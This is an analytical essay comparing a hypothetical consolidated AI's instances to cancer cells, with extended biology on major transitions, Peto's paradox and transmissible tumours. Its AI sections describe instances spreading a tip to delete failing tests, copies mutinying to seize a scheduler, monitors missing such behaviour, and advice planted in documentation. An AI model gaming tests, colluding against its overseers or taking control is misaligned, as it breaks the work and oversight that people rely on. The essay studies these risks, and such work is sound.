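# Would a consolidated AI face cancer-like defection by its own instances?

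## What would it mean for one AI's own instances to defect?

A major transition in evolution is an event in which units that once lived and reproduced on their own become parts of a larger individual. Cells became bodies when daughter cells stayed attached after division and, in time, most of them stopped reproducing independently and specialised in keeping the cluster alive. Insect colonies formed when daughters stayed in the nest and reared their mother's young instead of their own, as worker ants do. Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, describes the result as a stable, physically separate entity whose parts depend on one another, work towards common reproductive goals and have little conflict left between them. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026) states more briefly that the parts "share a reproductive fate". For example, a liver cell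 and its descendants die with the body, so its genes reach the next generation only through the body's eggs or sperm.

Some people expect many competing AIs to merge into one in the same way. The merged AI might not hold together, since bodies and colonies sometimes break down.

### From larger individuals to a single AI

The argument for a merger runs roughly like this:

1. Larger units have repeatedly absorbed smaller ones that used to compete with each other.
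2. How large a unit can grow depends a good deal on how cheaply its parts can communicate and coordinate.
3. AIs can copy themselves and coordinate more cheaply than organisms can.
4. So many competing AIs would tend to become one.

This is a reconstruction. No single text sets out all of these steps and defends each of them, though several authors argue for some.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge comes closest, in a series of self-described speculative blog posts. *Autarkic Agency Will Likely Migrate Upwards* (2026) argues that each human needs a full set of mental skills because humans can share thoughts only through language, which carries little at a time. AIs that could exchange their internal representations directly would not need this, and with enough bandwidth many of them might merge into a "networked super mind", a change he compares to the origin of multicellular life. But the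 post sets aside worlds in which one AI already runs everything, and its economic argument doesn't settle whether AIs would merge. Better communication makes a large organisation easier to run, but it also makes it easier to stay small and buy services from others. Firms and states have grown as communication improved, which favours merging, but the result could be different for AIs.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes a more modest version, in which many AI agents form "group agents", such as fully automated corporations, with goals distinct from those of their members. Someone might design such a group, or markets might produce one. The ease of copying is less disputed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) that a copied mind needs no time to grow up, so a population of such minds could double in days or less.

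If the process ran to completion, the result would be close to what Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, called a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A superintelligent machine could be a singleton, but so could a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a moral code that enough people enforce on each other. A singleton may also contain huge numbers of agents with their own goals. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life from Earth would eventually form one. He based this on a trend in human organisation, from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international bodies, and did not use cells or insects as evidence.

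A consolidated AI is a single AI system that formed by merging several systems or displacing the others, and that acts through many running copies. It may still have rivals, so it is not necessarily a singleton. According to Bostrom, a singleton's powers include the ability to prevent both internal and external threats to its supremacy. An AI with no rivals would therefore not be a singleton if it could not control its own copies.

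Other authors draw different conclusions from the same biology, so the analogy alone does not settle what would merge with what. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, take past transitions as evidence against a single giant mind. They attribute earlier jumps in intelligence to new social arrangements such as language, writing and bureaucracy, so they expect intelligence to grow "like a city" that includes both humans and AIs. Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry (co-author of the standard book on major transitions) warn of a "new major transition" in which evolving AI replaces or dominates humans, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*. This would not require any AIs to merge. Boudry thinks they overstate how near the danger is; in *Reply to Boudry* (2026),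 they answer that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting and that the high stakes call for precaution. Rainey and Hochberg envisage humans merging with AI, much as two microbes fused to produce complex cells, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence*.

The weakest step in the argument is from "larger" to "one". Major transitions have produced enormous numbers of competing bodies and colonies, but no organism that has displaced all the rest. In a talk, *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), Millidge gives the example of plankton, which compete fiercely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet no "uber-plankton" has taken over. Any one advantage has diminishing returns, and energy used for one trait is unavailable for another. Once a species becomes common, other species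 also gain more from specialising in beating it, which biologists call frequency-dependent selection. Similarly, AIs could form a coalition against one that is stronger than any single rival, and it may still be weaker than all of them together. The argument for a single AI therefore depends on something that biology does not supply. This could be a technological lead large enough to stop the others from catching up, which Bostrom considers plausible, or a situation in which AIs do better by merging their goals than by trading, which Millidge raises as a possibility.

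But defection could become a problem well short of that point, because even a merger of three AIs, or one company's fleet of copies, has parts that might turn against it.

### Failure from within

Bodies get cancer. In colonies of ants, bees and wasps, workers sometimes lay their own eggs, and other workers prevent it. Some lineages have gone back to living as separate units. According to Bourke, the first multicellular clusters were small and clonal, so their cells had identical genetic interests. As the number of cells grew, the risk of mutations that could cause cancer rose, and bodies began to need ways to control them.

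A consolidated AI would consist of copies, so the competition that a singleton is supposed to end could start again inside it if the copies vary and some variants get more computing time or more copies than others. Bostrom proposed a singleton in 2004 as a remedy for uncontrolled evolution among minds that can copy themselves, which he feared might wear away everything that people value. Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, similarly argues that competition could go on shaping the world unless a world government, strong coordination between states or a strong advantage for defenders stops it. Bostrom wrote in 2005 that a singleton might be "perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it prevent internal challenges. Whether an AI could prevent challenges from its own copies is an open question.

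### What counts as a part of an AI

An animal's parts are fairly easy to pick out. An AI's are not. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and an operator can load the same weights onto many machines at once. Each running copy then works from its own context, meaning the text, notes and memory in front of it, and two copies with identical weights can behave quite differently because their contexts differ. At least five things could count as a part:

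| Part | What it is | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Instance | One running copy of a model | Its context |
| Subagent | An instance or smaller model that another AI starts for part of a task | Its instructions, and sometimes its weights |
| Fork | A copy of the weights that someone runs or develops separately | Who controls it and, in time, perhaps its weights |
| Fine-tuned copy | A copy whose weights have changed through further training | Its weights |
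| Persona | A stable character that a model can adopt | A pattern of behaviour that other models may be able to reproduce |

Jan Kulveit's essay *The Pando Problem* is named after Pando, a grove of about 47,000 genetically identical aspens in Utah that grow from one root system. Chopping down one tree leaves the others standing, which makes each tree look like an individual. Yet the whole grove is also, by some estimates, the largest single organism on Earth, at 6,600 tons. Kulveit thinks the individuality of AI systems is about as strange.

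Kulveit suggests that one AI could mean a single conversation, or a model, meaning everything that runs on the same weights. It could also mean a model family, whose weights change between versions while the name and character stay much the same. A character can also be separated from its weights. The weights behind the helpful assistant Claude could support a sneaky character too, whom Kulveit names Fraud, and he thinks someone with enough data could probably fine-tune a different model to reproduce Claude. The broadest definition includes all of today's leading AIs, which share so much training data and design that they might act as a loose collective with nobody directing it. These are ways of looking at the systems, not experimental findings.

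Some candidates for defection are smaller. Evans and colleagues report that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 work through hard problems by a kind of internal debate between distinct perspectives. Such a perspective normally ends with the chain of reasoning that contains it, so it has little chance to pass anything on.

Where we draw the line between one agent and another matters in practice because many safety schemes set one AI to check or compete with another, and game theory's predictions depend on who counts as a player. Kulveit suggests holding a toothpick in each hand and making the right hand fence against the left. A real fight is almost impossible because whatever moves one hand knows too much about the other. An AI that checks its own copy's work may be in the same position, though how far copies act as one has to be tested by experiment.

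Suppose a company runs a thousand instances of one model to maintain its software. The instances leave tips for each other in a shared file. A scheduler keeps replacing old instances with new ones, and gives the new ones the tips associated with the most finished tasks. One instance discovers that deleting a failing test finishes a task faster than repairing the fault, and adds this to the file. A week later, three hundred instances are deleting tests, and the software is full of faults. Which instances, if any, have defected?

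If the parts are instances, one defected and the rest followed its bad advice. That instance probably shut down days ago, when its session ended. If a part is a tip together with the instances that carry it, the defector is a lineage of three hundred instances, and shutting them down achieves little while the tip stays in the file. If the boundary is drawn around the weights, no instance broke away from the others. Any of the thousand would presumably have written much the same tip after the same session, so the fault lies in a disposition they all share. If another vendor's model read the file and took up the same habit, the defector would no longer coincide with one set of weights. And if the whole includes the company's engineers, one could say that the fleet defected from them. Each answer suggests a different repair: stopping an instance, deleting a tip, retraining the model, or changing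 what the scheduler rewards.

The whole can be just as hard to identify. *The Hermon Moment* (2026) discusses a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which agents used a common infrastructure. The paper calls the higher-level order that grew out of this use "the Board". Nobody had set up an agent of that name, but its conventions and assignments outlasted individual agents, and only some agents obeyed its rules. Those that disobeyed were defectors relative to the Board, but they may have been the loyal ones relative to the people who ran the experiment.

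The comparison with cancer is most useful if we treat the consolidated AI as the whole, which consists of its weights, running copies, shared memory, and the systems that assign work and computing time. A part is anything inside it that can carry a change and do better or worse because of that change. In the software example, the tip and its carriers fit this description.

### Cancer-like defection

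A part of a consolidated AI defects in a cancer-like way when three conditions hold together:

1. The part acquires a change that it passes on.
2. It gains copies or resources because of the change.
3. The change harms the whole.

A tumour meets all of these conditions. A mutation passes from a cell to its daughter cells, it lets them divide when normal cells would stop, and the growth damages the body. *Principles of cooperation* (2015) similarly treats cancer as one of several forms of cheating in cooperative systems, and argues that larger-scale cooperation needs more sophisticated and resource-intensive ways to suppress cheaters.

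In an AI, the change might be in the weights of a fine-tuned copy, or only in a note that one instance leaves for the next. The part might gain more instances, more computing time, or more space in shared memory, but it has to gain these because of the change. If the scheduler picked tips at random, the advice to delete tests would spread no faster on average than any other tip. It would still do damage, and it might become common by luck, but the system would not be favouring it.

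Harm to the whole is the condition most open to dispute, because judging it requires first deciding what the whole is for. Rivalry between parts is not enough to count as harm. Bourke makes a similar point about bodies, where cells that reproduce and cells that maintain the body draw on the same resources. Because all of these cells carry the same genes, dividing resources between them is a trade-off, not a conflict of interest. Two instances that compete for computing time under rules that serve the whole are in a comparable position. Evans and colleagues go further and regard conflict between AI perspectives as a resource.

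None of the conditions requires intention or intelligence. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research notes in its account of evolving AI that the rabies virus has evolved to manipulate mammals far cleverer than itself. A tip in a text file would not need a plan to meet the conditions either.

This separates cancer-like defection from a planned mutiny. In a mutiny, some of the thousand instances would decide they want control of the scheduler and act together to take it. A mutiny doesn't need an inherited change to spread first, and identical copies might even be better at it than varied ones. Kulveit suggests in *The Pando Problem* that AIs that expect similar AIs to act as they do could coordinate without exchanging messages. Monitors that look for hostile plans might catch a mutiny but miss the tip about tests, because each instance that follows the tip is only trying to finish its task.

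An ordinary malfunction can be widespread without counting as defection. Suppose an update to the weights makes all thousand instances misread dates. The fault does harm and every new instance inherits it, but no instance gets more copies or computing time from it. This is a correlated failure, in which one cause produces the same fault in many copies at once, and restoring the old weights fixes it.

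With an infection, the change comes from outside. An attacker could hide the same advice about deleting tests in a software package's documentation, where an instance reads it and copies it into the shared file. The advice then spreads exactly as the home-grown tip did, and the same internal checks would have to catch it. Better screening of incoming text might have kept the attacker's version out, but it would not have stopped advice that an instance invented. An episode can also begin as an infection and continue as cancer-like defection, if instances alter the planted advice and the scheduler favours the altered versions.

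Parts can also leave without defecting. The company might give a subsidiary a copy of the weights to develop as it likes. The fork would then gain resources and independence with the consent of the parent AI, which would keep working as before. Similarly, when a honeybee colony swarms, part of it leaves to found a new nest. If the fork later takes customers from its parent, the two are competing as separate AIs. The fork would have defected only if it had used the parent's computing power or memory to leave, against the parent's rules and at the parent's expense.

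## Why do bodies get cancer, and what keeps it in check?

A body begins as one fertilised egg. Each time a cell divides, it copies its DNA, and some copies contain errors, so the body's cells become less genetically alike as it develops. According to *How elephants beat cancer* (Gaughran, Pless and Stearns, 2016), a person's DNA has been copied about 30 trillion times by adulthood. Most errors have no effect, but a few, called driver mutations, make a cell divide more often or die less readily.

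Suppose a tissue stays the same size, so that each cell leaves on average one living descendant per round of division. A mutant cell that leaves 1.1 would have about 14,000 descendants after 100 rounds. The mutation becomes common because cells that carry it leave more cells, whether or not the body benefits. Most adult cancers need five or six mutations, according to *Peto’s paradox revisited (revisited, revisited, revisited, and revisited yet again)* (Lynch, 2025). The clone's growth helps explain how one lineage can collect that many, because a second driver mutation could then occur in any of about 14,000 cells instead of just one.

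A mutant cell can benefit in ways other than dividing quickly. *Cancer Prevalence Across Vertebrates*, a survey of animal post-mortems by Zachary Compton and colleagues, describes the body as a cooperative system whose cells limit their division, share resources, die when they should and maintain their surroundings. A cell that stops doing any of these may gain an advantage at its neighbours' expense.

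### Why close relatedness does not prevent it

Biologists usually explain cooperation between relatives with Hamilton's rule, under which selection favours helping when b × r₁ > c × r₂. The number of extra relatives the helper raises is b, and r₁ is its relatedness to them. The number of its own offspring it gives up is c, and r₂ is its relatedness to those offspring. In a new clone of cells, r₁ and r₂ both equal 1, so selection favours helping whenever b is larger than c.

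But those values apply only to genes that every cell inherited from the fertilised egg. A driver mutation, which helps a tumour grow, arises later in one cell and passes to that cell's descendants but not to the eggs or sperm. Bourke points out that such mutations are unrelated to the genes at the same positions in the eggs and sperm. The tumour and the body may match at billions of other positions, but this doesn't favour restraint, because restraint by the tumour's cells would do nothing to spread the driver mutation. Selection among cells favours those that multiply faster, even though the tumour will usually die with the body.

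Biologists disagree about how much this matters for evolution. Jacobus Boomsma argues that conflict had a very limited role in the major transitions, partly because conflict inside an organism affects how it divides resources and not how it acquires them. Bourke agrees that the first clonal bodies had no conflict to resolve, but notes that cancers can severely damage a body even though they evolve only within its lifetime. He adds that lineages overwhelmed by internal conflict would have died out, so we would not see them today. Living animals are therefore a biased sample, and their stability is weak evidence that large individuals are stable in general.

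### Relatives and unrelated partners

The biologist David Queller divided the major transitions into two kinds. Fraternal transitions unite relatives, as when cells formed bodies and insect families formed colonies. Egalitarian transitions unite unrelated partners. The standard example is the complex cell, which arose when one microbe engulfed another whose descendants became mitochondria, the parts of the cell that supply most of its energy.

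Fraternal partners start with largely shared interests, and the remaining conflicts depend on how closely related they are. Conflict arises in a clone only after a mutation, but it exists in a family from the start. A honeybee worker can lay unfertilised eggs, which become sons. She is related to her own son by 0.5 and to a brother by only 0.25, so she gains by laying. But a honeybee queen mates with many males, so most workers are half-sisters, and a worker is related to a half-sister's son by only 0.125. The other workers therefore do better by eating such eggs and rearing the queen's sons, which biologists call worker policing. Family members can also fight over who replaces the queen, a conflict that has no counterpart in a clone of cells.

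When partners merge in an egalitarian transition, each can gain by reproducing faster than the other or without it. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* notes that such a merger needs a way to align the partners' reproduction and pass both on together. Most animals inherit mitochondria only from the mother, which keeps different mitochondrial lineages from competing inside the same offspring.

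A consolidated AI could form by either route. If copies of one model displaced all other systems, the result would resemble a fraternal transition, and the main risk would come from differences that arose among the copies later. A merger of models from different developers would be closer to an egalitarian transition, and the models would differ from the start.

### What holds cells back

Each animal grows from a single cell. A mutation that arises in a lung or a leg dies with that body, and the next body starts with almost no variation among its cells. A harmful mutation in the egg affects the whole offspring, so selection among animals can remove it. If animals reproduced by shedding lumps of mixed tissue instead, a cheating cell line could be passed on and make up more of the body in every generation. This single-cell bottleneck limits what passes between generations, but it doesn't stop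 new mutations from arising as the body grows.

Many animals also have a separate germline: early in development, they set aside the cells that will make eggs or sperm. A skin tumour's cells cannot become eggs or sperm, however large it grows, so the tumour can kill the animal but can't spread through its offspring. Bourke discusses Reeve and Jeanne's hypothesis about why an early germline evolved. A cell line that mutates less than the others will be more closely related to each of them, on average, than they are to one another. The other lines then do best by leaving reproduction to it.

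Programmed cell death removes damaged cells before they can multiply. The protein p53, which cells make from the gene TP53, can stop a damaged cell from dividing or trigger its death. *What Animal Cancers teach us about Human Biology* reports TP53 mutations in more than half of all cancers, ranging from under 5% of cervical cancers to 90% of ovarian cancers. People with Li-Fraumeni syndrome have only one working copy of the gene instead of the usual two, and their lifetime risk of cancer is above 90%. The weakness of this restraint is that it sits inside the cell it has to control, so a mutation in that cell can switch it off.

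Most body cells can also divide only a limited number of times, because the protective ends of their chromosomes wear down. This limits how far a mutant lineage can expand unless it can rebuild the ends, usually with the enzyme telomerase. The transmissible dog tumour described below renews itself this way, according to *Divergent DNA methylation patterns and gene expression in MYC and CDKN2B*.

Other restraints come from outside the cell. Normal cells tend to stop dividing when they touch their neighbours. Naked mole rats, which live very long for their size, have cells that are extremely sensitive to this contact (Sulak, Fong and colleagues, 2016, *TP53 copy number expansion*). The immune system kills many of the abnormal cells that escape their internal controls. But it can only kill cells it recognises, so the tumour cells that survive tend to be those that show fewer signs of being abnormal.

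*Towards a more robust comparative oncology* notes that these defences take a lot of energy and compete with other vital functions. Stronger defences could also do harm. A tissue whose cells could never divide would not heal, and an immune system that attacked every slightly unusual cell would destroy healthy tissue. Bodies avoid these problems by limiting their defences, which lets some cancers develop.

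### Do larger animals get more cancer?

In the 1970s, the epidemiologist Richard Peto noticed that larger, longer-lived animals didn't seem to get more cancer, although they should if every cell carries some risk. According to *Peto's Paradox* (Tollis, Boddy and Maley, 2017), humans have about 1,000 times as many cells as mice and live about 30 times as long, yet the two species do not have vastly different risks of cancer.

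Lynch gives Peto's expectation as a formula, K ≈ Dt⁶, where K is a species' intrinsic cancer risk, D its maximum body size and t its maximum lifespan. The sixth power is there because cancer needs about six mutations, each of which becomes more likely with time. Doubling the size doubles the risk, but doubling the lifespan multiplies it by 64. A human is about 1,000 times the size of a mouse and lives about 30 times as long, so the formula puts human risk at 1,000 × 30⁶, or about 700 billion, times that of a mouse. Risk cannot exceed 100%, so in practice the formula predicts that every human would get cancer. In a more detailed model from *Resolving Peto's paradox*, a 1% lifetime risk in a mouse likewise becomes 100% at the size and lifespan of a human or a blue whale, if nothing else changes.

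The reasoning holds within a species. *Cancer risk across mammals* notes that larger humans and larger dogs are more likely to develop cancer than smaller ones. So something else must differ between species.

Elephants provide the best-known evidence. *Potential Mechanisms for Cancer Resistance in Elephants* (Abegglen, Caulin and colleagues, 2015) examined zoo records for 36 mammal species, from a 51-gram striped grass mouse to a 4,800-kilogram elephant, and found no rise in cancer deaths with size or lifespan. Based on 644 recorded elephant deaths, it estimated that cancer kills 4.81% of elephants (95% interval 3.14% to 6.49%), compared with 11% to 25% of humans. African elephants have at least 20 copies of the gene TP53, where humans have one. When the team exposed white blood cells to radiation, programmed cell death occurred in 14.6% of elephant cells, 7.2% of cells from healthy people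 and 2.7% of cells from people with Li-Fraumeni syndrome. These rates rose with the number of working TP53 copies, though the elephant figure came from repeated tests on a single animal.

Abegglen and colleagues calculated that only a 2.17-fold drop in the mutation rate would be enough to offset the added cancer risk from an elephant's mass, which is 100 times a human's. If a cancer needs six mutations, making each one 2.17 times rarer makes the full set about 100 times rarer.

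Sulak and colleagues estimated that there were 3 to 8 extra copies of the gene in the extinct American mastodon, about 14 in two species of mammoth and 12 to 17 in the Asian elephant. The number began to rise quickly about 40 million years ago and grew roughly in step with the animals' size. Many of the extra copies can produce only shortened proteins, but adding elephant copies to other species' cells made those cells more responsive to DNA damage. That response makes it more likely that the copies helped keep cancer in check, although the match with body size comes from only one branch of the mammals.

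In 2025, several studies questioned whether the paradox exists. The published version of Compton's survey, *Cancer Prevalence across Vertebrates* (2025), used 16,049 post-mortem records from 292 species and found that malignant cancer rises with adult mass, but only after allowing for the length of pregnancy. *No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates* (Butler, Baker and colleagues, 2025) used data from the same survey to model the number of cancers in each of 263 species, where most earlier work had used percentages. It found more cancer in larger species among amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals, and concluded that the paradox was false.

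The increase is small, however. For birds and mammals, their estimate implies about 2.4 times as many malignant cancers for a thousandfold increase in body mass. Peto's formula would give a thousand times as many, even before counting the longer lives of large animals. Simons (2025) makes this objection in *Peto's paradox's relevance is off the scale*, and reads the same results as a rise from about 2.5% to about 7% across a roughly 3,000-fold range of mass. Compton, Vincze and colleagues (2025) also reply, in *Paradoxical indeed*, that Peto never claimed that size and cancer were unrelated, only that cancer rose far less than the number of cells would suggest. Lynch accepts that the paradox is false in the strict sense that size makes no difference, but true in the looser sense that large animals have less cancer than their size predicts. The looser sense is closer to Peto's original puzzle,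 and the new data support it.

Butler and colleagues also found that birds and mammals whose ancestors changed size quickly have less cancer than others of the same size. They link this history to a 56% lower predicted rate of malignancy in the Asian elephant, about the rate expected in an animal a tenth of its size. They think better defences evolved along with larger bodies. Compton and colleagues are unconvinced, because this measure of size change counts rapid shrinking as well as rapid growth, and defences might lag behind a sudden change in size. They also cite two studies that disagree about how often Asian elephants get cancer. Both found tumours in about 41% of the elephants, but one put the share with malignant tumours at 0.4% and the other at 14.6%.

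Wensink (2016), in *Size, longevity and cancer*, calls the paradox circular, since large animals could become large only because they resisted cancer. This argument explains why the animals we see have good defences, but it also weakens any comparison with a single AI. Elephants inherited their controls from the ancestors that survived. A consolidated AI with no rivals would have no population of similar AIs in which selection could favour the well-controlled ones, so its controls would have to come from its designers, from itself or from whatever it kept of its earlier history.

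### Tumours that outlive their hosts

An ordinary tumour may evolve for years inside one person, but its cells die when that person does, because human cancers do not normally pass to other people. *The devil is in the details* (Storfer, Hohenlohe and colleagues, 2018) mentions only rare exceptions, in which cancer passed to transplant patients with suppressed immune systems or from mothers to fetuses.

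One dog's tumour has outlived the dog by thousands of years. The canine transmissible venereal tumour spreads when living cancer cells pass from one dog to another during mating. Baez-Ortega, Gori and colleagues (2019), in *Somatic evolution and global expansion of an ancient transmissible cancer lineage*, sequenced the protein-coding DNA of 546 of these tumours from 43 countries. They used mutations that build up at a steady rate to estimate that the founder dog lived about 6,220 years ago (95% interval 4,148 to 8,508 years). An earlier estimate, in *Mitochondrial genetic diversity, selection and recombination in a canine transmissible cancer*, was about 11,000 years. The tumour probably began in Central or Northern Asia, reached the Americas about 500 years ago and was present in dogs worldwide by about a century ago. Ships most likely helped it spread.

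The tumour needed a route to new hosts and a way to survive their immune systems. According to *Immunology of naturally transmissible tumours*, it typically grows for a while and then stalls or shrinks, and it rarely kills dogs other than puppies and those with weak immune systems. This helps the tumour spread, because although the lineage no longer depends on its founder's body, it still needs a host, and a dog that stays alive can go on mating and passing it on.

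Baez-Ortega and colleagues found little sign in the tumour's DNA of continuing selection for new advantages, so it doesn't seem to have kept getting better at spreading. Most changes seem to have spread by chance, and harmful mutations may be piling up because the tumour reproduces without sex. It has sometimes taken in DNA from its hosts, capturing dogs' mitochondria at least five times. *Horizontal transfer of nuclear DNA in transmissible cancer* (Gori, Baez-Ortega and colleagues, 2025) reports that one branch also took up a stretch of about 15 million DNA letters from a dog's cell nucleus some 2,000 years ago.

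Such escapes are rare. Baez-Ortega and colleagues counted only eight transmissible cancers observed in nature. Three occur in mammals: the dog tumour and two that Tasmanian devils spread by biting. But one such cancer can last for thousands of years. The dog tumour largely disappeared from many Western countries in the twentieth century because people stopped letting dogs roam freely, which kept it from spreading between hosts even though dogs' own defences had not improved.

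A defecting lineage can also become a useful part of a new whole. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* describes experiments in which mutant microbes that exploited simple groups came to seed new groups, much as a germline produces new organisms. This happened only under suitable ecological conditions, so exploitation does not reliably turn into cooperation.

The Cape honeybee of South Africa has produced something like a transmissible cancer of bee colonies. Cape workers can lay unfertilised eggs that develop into daughters nearly genetically identical to their mothers. In 1990, beekeepers moved Cape colonies north into the range of a neighbouring subspecies, and the descendants of a single Cape worker have been spreading through that subspecies' colonies ever since. These clones lay eggs that the host workers often fail to remove, and they do little of the colony's work. The colony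 dwindles and dies, and some of the clones move to another.

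## When can a higher-level individual break back up into its parts?

The Cape honeybee clones ruin one colony after another, but they still need colonies to live in. This kind of defection leaves the larger individual in existence, at least for a while. In a reversal, the parts resume independent lives and the larger individual disappears. A reversal doesn't require cheating. If a chain of bacteria falls apart into single cells that all do well, no cell has exploited another.

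Biologists have mostly studied defection. Libby, Conlin and colleagues (2016), in *Stabilizing multicellularity through ratcheting*, instead study what happens when conditions change and single cells start to do better than groups. The restraints that protect bodies from cancer don't help much in this case, because even a group of genetically identical cells can break up if its cells do better alone.

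Defection can also break a higher-level individual back up into its parts. NASA's *How did multicellular life evolve* describes microbial mats held together by a glue that the cells make. A cell that stops making glue saves resources while its neighbours hold the mat together, but as such cells multiply, the mat falls apart and the cells can then live singly. Contagious tumours cannot live independently because they still need a host, and *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality* (Wilmsen and Kost, 2026) puts them in the same class as viruses.

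### Facultative and obligate parts

A part is facultative if it can still live and reproduce alone, and obligate if it cannot. The slime mould *Dictyostelium* is a standard example of a facultative group. Its cells can live as separate amoebae for many generations and gather into a many-celled body only when food runs out. Higher termites are obligate because their workers cannot produce offspring and their queens cannot rear offspring without workers.

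Dependence can be one-sided. A parasite may be unable to reproduce without its host, while the host would do better without the parasite. Dependence also varies with the environment. Nguyen, van Baalen and colleagues (2020) write in *On the difficult evolutionary transition from the free-living lifestyle to obligate symbiosis* that many partners that seem inseparable in nature can grow separately in a laboratory. They therefore treat facultative and obligate dependence as regions of a continuum, and call a partner obligate only if it has completely given up independent reproduction.

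How much internal conflict a group has and how easily it can break up are separate properties. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, West, Fisher and colleagues (2015) require both mutual dependence and negligible conflict for a major transition, and list species that have only one of the two. Social aphids have little conflict, but their groups may break up easily because breeding females can still reproduce without soldiers and workers. *Melipona* bees depend on their colonies, so they may be unable to split up even though 5% to 14% of individuals wastefully compete to become queens.

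How a group forms also matters. West and colleagues note that obligate multicellularity has evolved only where daughter cells stay together after division, as in animals and plants. Groups that form when separate cells come together have remained facultative, even when the cells are very closely related. This pattern holds across many independent lineages, which makes it better evidence than any single example, but it does not by itself explain why cells that stay together lose the ability to live apart.

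### Why mitochondria cannot leave

One explanation for why a higher-level individual stays together is that parts that have reproduced within it for long enough may lose the ability to reproduce alone. John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry called this "contingent irreversibility" in their 1995 book on the major transitions, and the biologist Mark Pagel explained it in his review of the book, *Selfish rebels in a parliament of genes* (Times Higher Education, 1995). Mitochondria, for example, were once free-living bacteria but would now die outside the cell.

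Most of the genes that the mitochondrion's bacterial ancestor needed have disappeared or moved to the cell's nucleus, so a mitochondrion outside the cell would lack the instructions for most of its own proteins. The nucleus also tightly controls how fast mitochondria replicate. The merger became irreversible because of changes that came after it. The bacterium did not have to lose its independence to move in, and if it had kept its genes, it might still be able to leave.

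*Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0* (Szathmáry, 2015) applies the idea to a much earlier stage of life. Suppose two primitive cell lineages have partly different genetic codes, so that each can build proteins from some amino acids that the other cannot use. If the lineages merge, each one's special amino acids gradually become part of the other's proteins, including the enzymes that make the codes work. Neither code can then function without the other, and there is "practically no way back". This reconstruction is hypothetical, but it shows how two partners can become inseparable without either losing any genes.

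Parts can lose their independence in at least two ways. A part that specialises in one job may lose the ability to do others. Parts can also lose abilities by chance. For example, bacteria that live inside a host often have small, asexual populations, in which natural selection is too weak to preserve every slightly useful gene. The host may then evolve to do what the bacteria no longer can. West and colleagues give examples of hosts that have become dependent too, such as worms that can no longer excrete their own waste and rely on bacteria to do it. But they say there is almost no research on why particular abilities disappear, so the general account is plausible but mostly untested.

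Some parasites of humans have lost even their mitochondria, and various lineages have lost their plastids, the structures that carry out photosynthesis in plants and algae. In these cases, the host survived without the part, but the part did not go back to living as a bacterium. A merger can therefore be reversible for one partner and irreversible for the other.

Major transitions seem permanent partly because of how biologists define them. West and colleagues count a transition as complete only when the parts can no longer reproduce alone. Boomsma, whose framework Bourke summarises, dates even the start of a transition to when the parts become irreversibly committed. Under either definition, a group that easily breaks up has not made a major transition. A more informative question is how a group that can break up becomes one that can't.

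### When do cells do better alone?

Simple groups are easy to form. In two separate experiments with baker's yeast, losing one gene's function was enough to turn single cells into clusters. Breaking up may be easy too, and Libby and colleagues collect evidence that cells would often benefit from it. Clustered yeast had 10% lower fitness than single cells when the experimenters stopped selecting for cells that sink quickly. Mat-forming *Pseudomonas* bacteria had 20% lower fitness than their single-celled ancestors in conditions where a mat gave no benefit. One green alga forms colonies when it detects chemicals from a predator, but single cells displace the colonies when the predator is absent.

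*Adaptive evolutionary trajectories in complexity* derives a condition for when grouping is worth its cost. In this model, cells on the inside of a group are sheltered from a harsh environment by the cells on the outside. A life cycle that includes a group stage does better than a purely single-celled one when

bτ < R − ln(1 + R).

Here bτ is the growth that cells lose when groups break apart, and R is the number of inner cells per outer cell when the group first forms. With no inner cells, the right-hand side is 0, so any lost growth favours living alone. Grouping is favoured when bτ is below about 0.31 for R = 1, or below about 1.61 for R = 3. The formula assumes that the harsh conditions last until no sheltered cells remain.

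Such comparisons can mislead when they cover different periods. In one experiment, groups of *Pseudomonas* evolved to persist better while their cells did worse in separate growth tests. In *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality*, Bourrat, Doulcier and colleagues (2022) argue that this doesn't show the groups gained at their cells' expense, because the experiment measured groups over a whole life cycle and cells over only part of one. They show mathematically that cells and groups must have equal fitness when measured over the same period, provided that the mix of group sizes is stable. To find out whether leaving benefits a cell, one therefore has to compare a cell that leaves with one that stays, over the same period and the same changes in the environment. A cell that multiplies faster for a week may still have fewer descendants after a year if predators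 arrive in the second week.

### Traits that make a return harder

A ratchet is a device that turns in only one direction. In *Ratcheting the evolution of multicellularity*, Libby and Ratcliff use the word for a process in which cells acquire traits that help them inside a group but harm them outside it. The build-up of these traits, called entrenchment, makes leaving the group harmful and eventually impossible.

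The 2016 model by Libby and colleagues includes lone cells and group cells, in an environment that sometimes favours one kind and sometimes the other. In each round, the population grows to 100,000 cells, then 100 chosen at random survive to start the next round. Cells occasionally switch kinds or acquire a mutation that makes them fitter.

Suppose that conditions currently favour lone cells, which have a fitness of 1, while group cells have a fitness of 0.9. A cell that leaves the group therefore gains 0.1. Now suppose that, during an earlier period when groups did better, the group cells acquired a mutation that raised their fitness by 0.03 in those conditions. The model assumes that a fifth of this benefit, 0.006, carries over to conditions that favour lone cells. If the mutation is a ratcheting one, it also takes 0.03 from the fitness of any descendant that goes back to living alone.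 The effects of several such mutations add up:

| Ratcheting mutations | Fitness of a lone cell | Fitness of a group cell | Gain from leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.900 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.970 | 0.906 | 0.064 |
| 2 | 0.940 | 0.912 | 0.028 |
| 3 | 0.910 | 0.918 | −0.008 |

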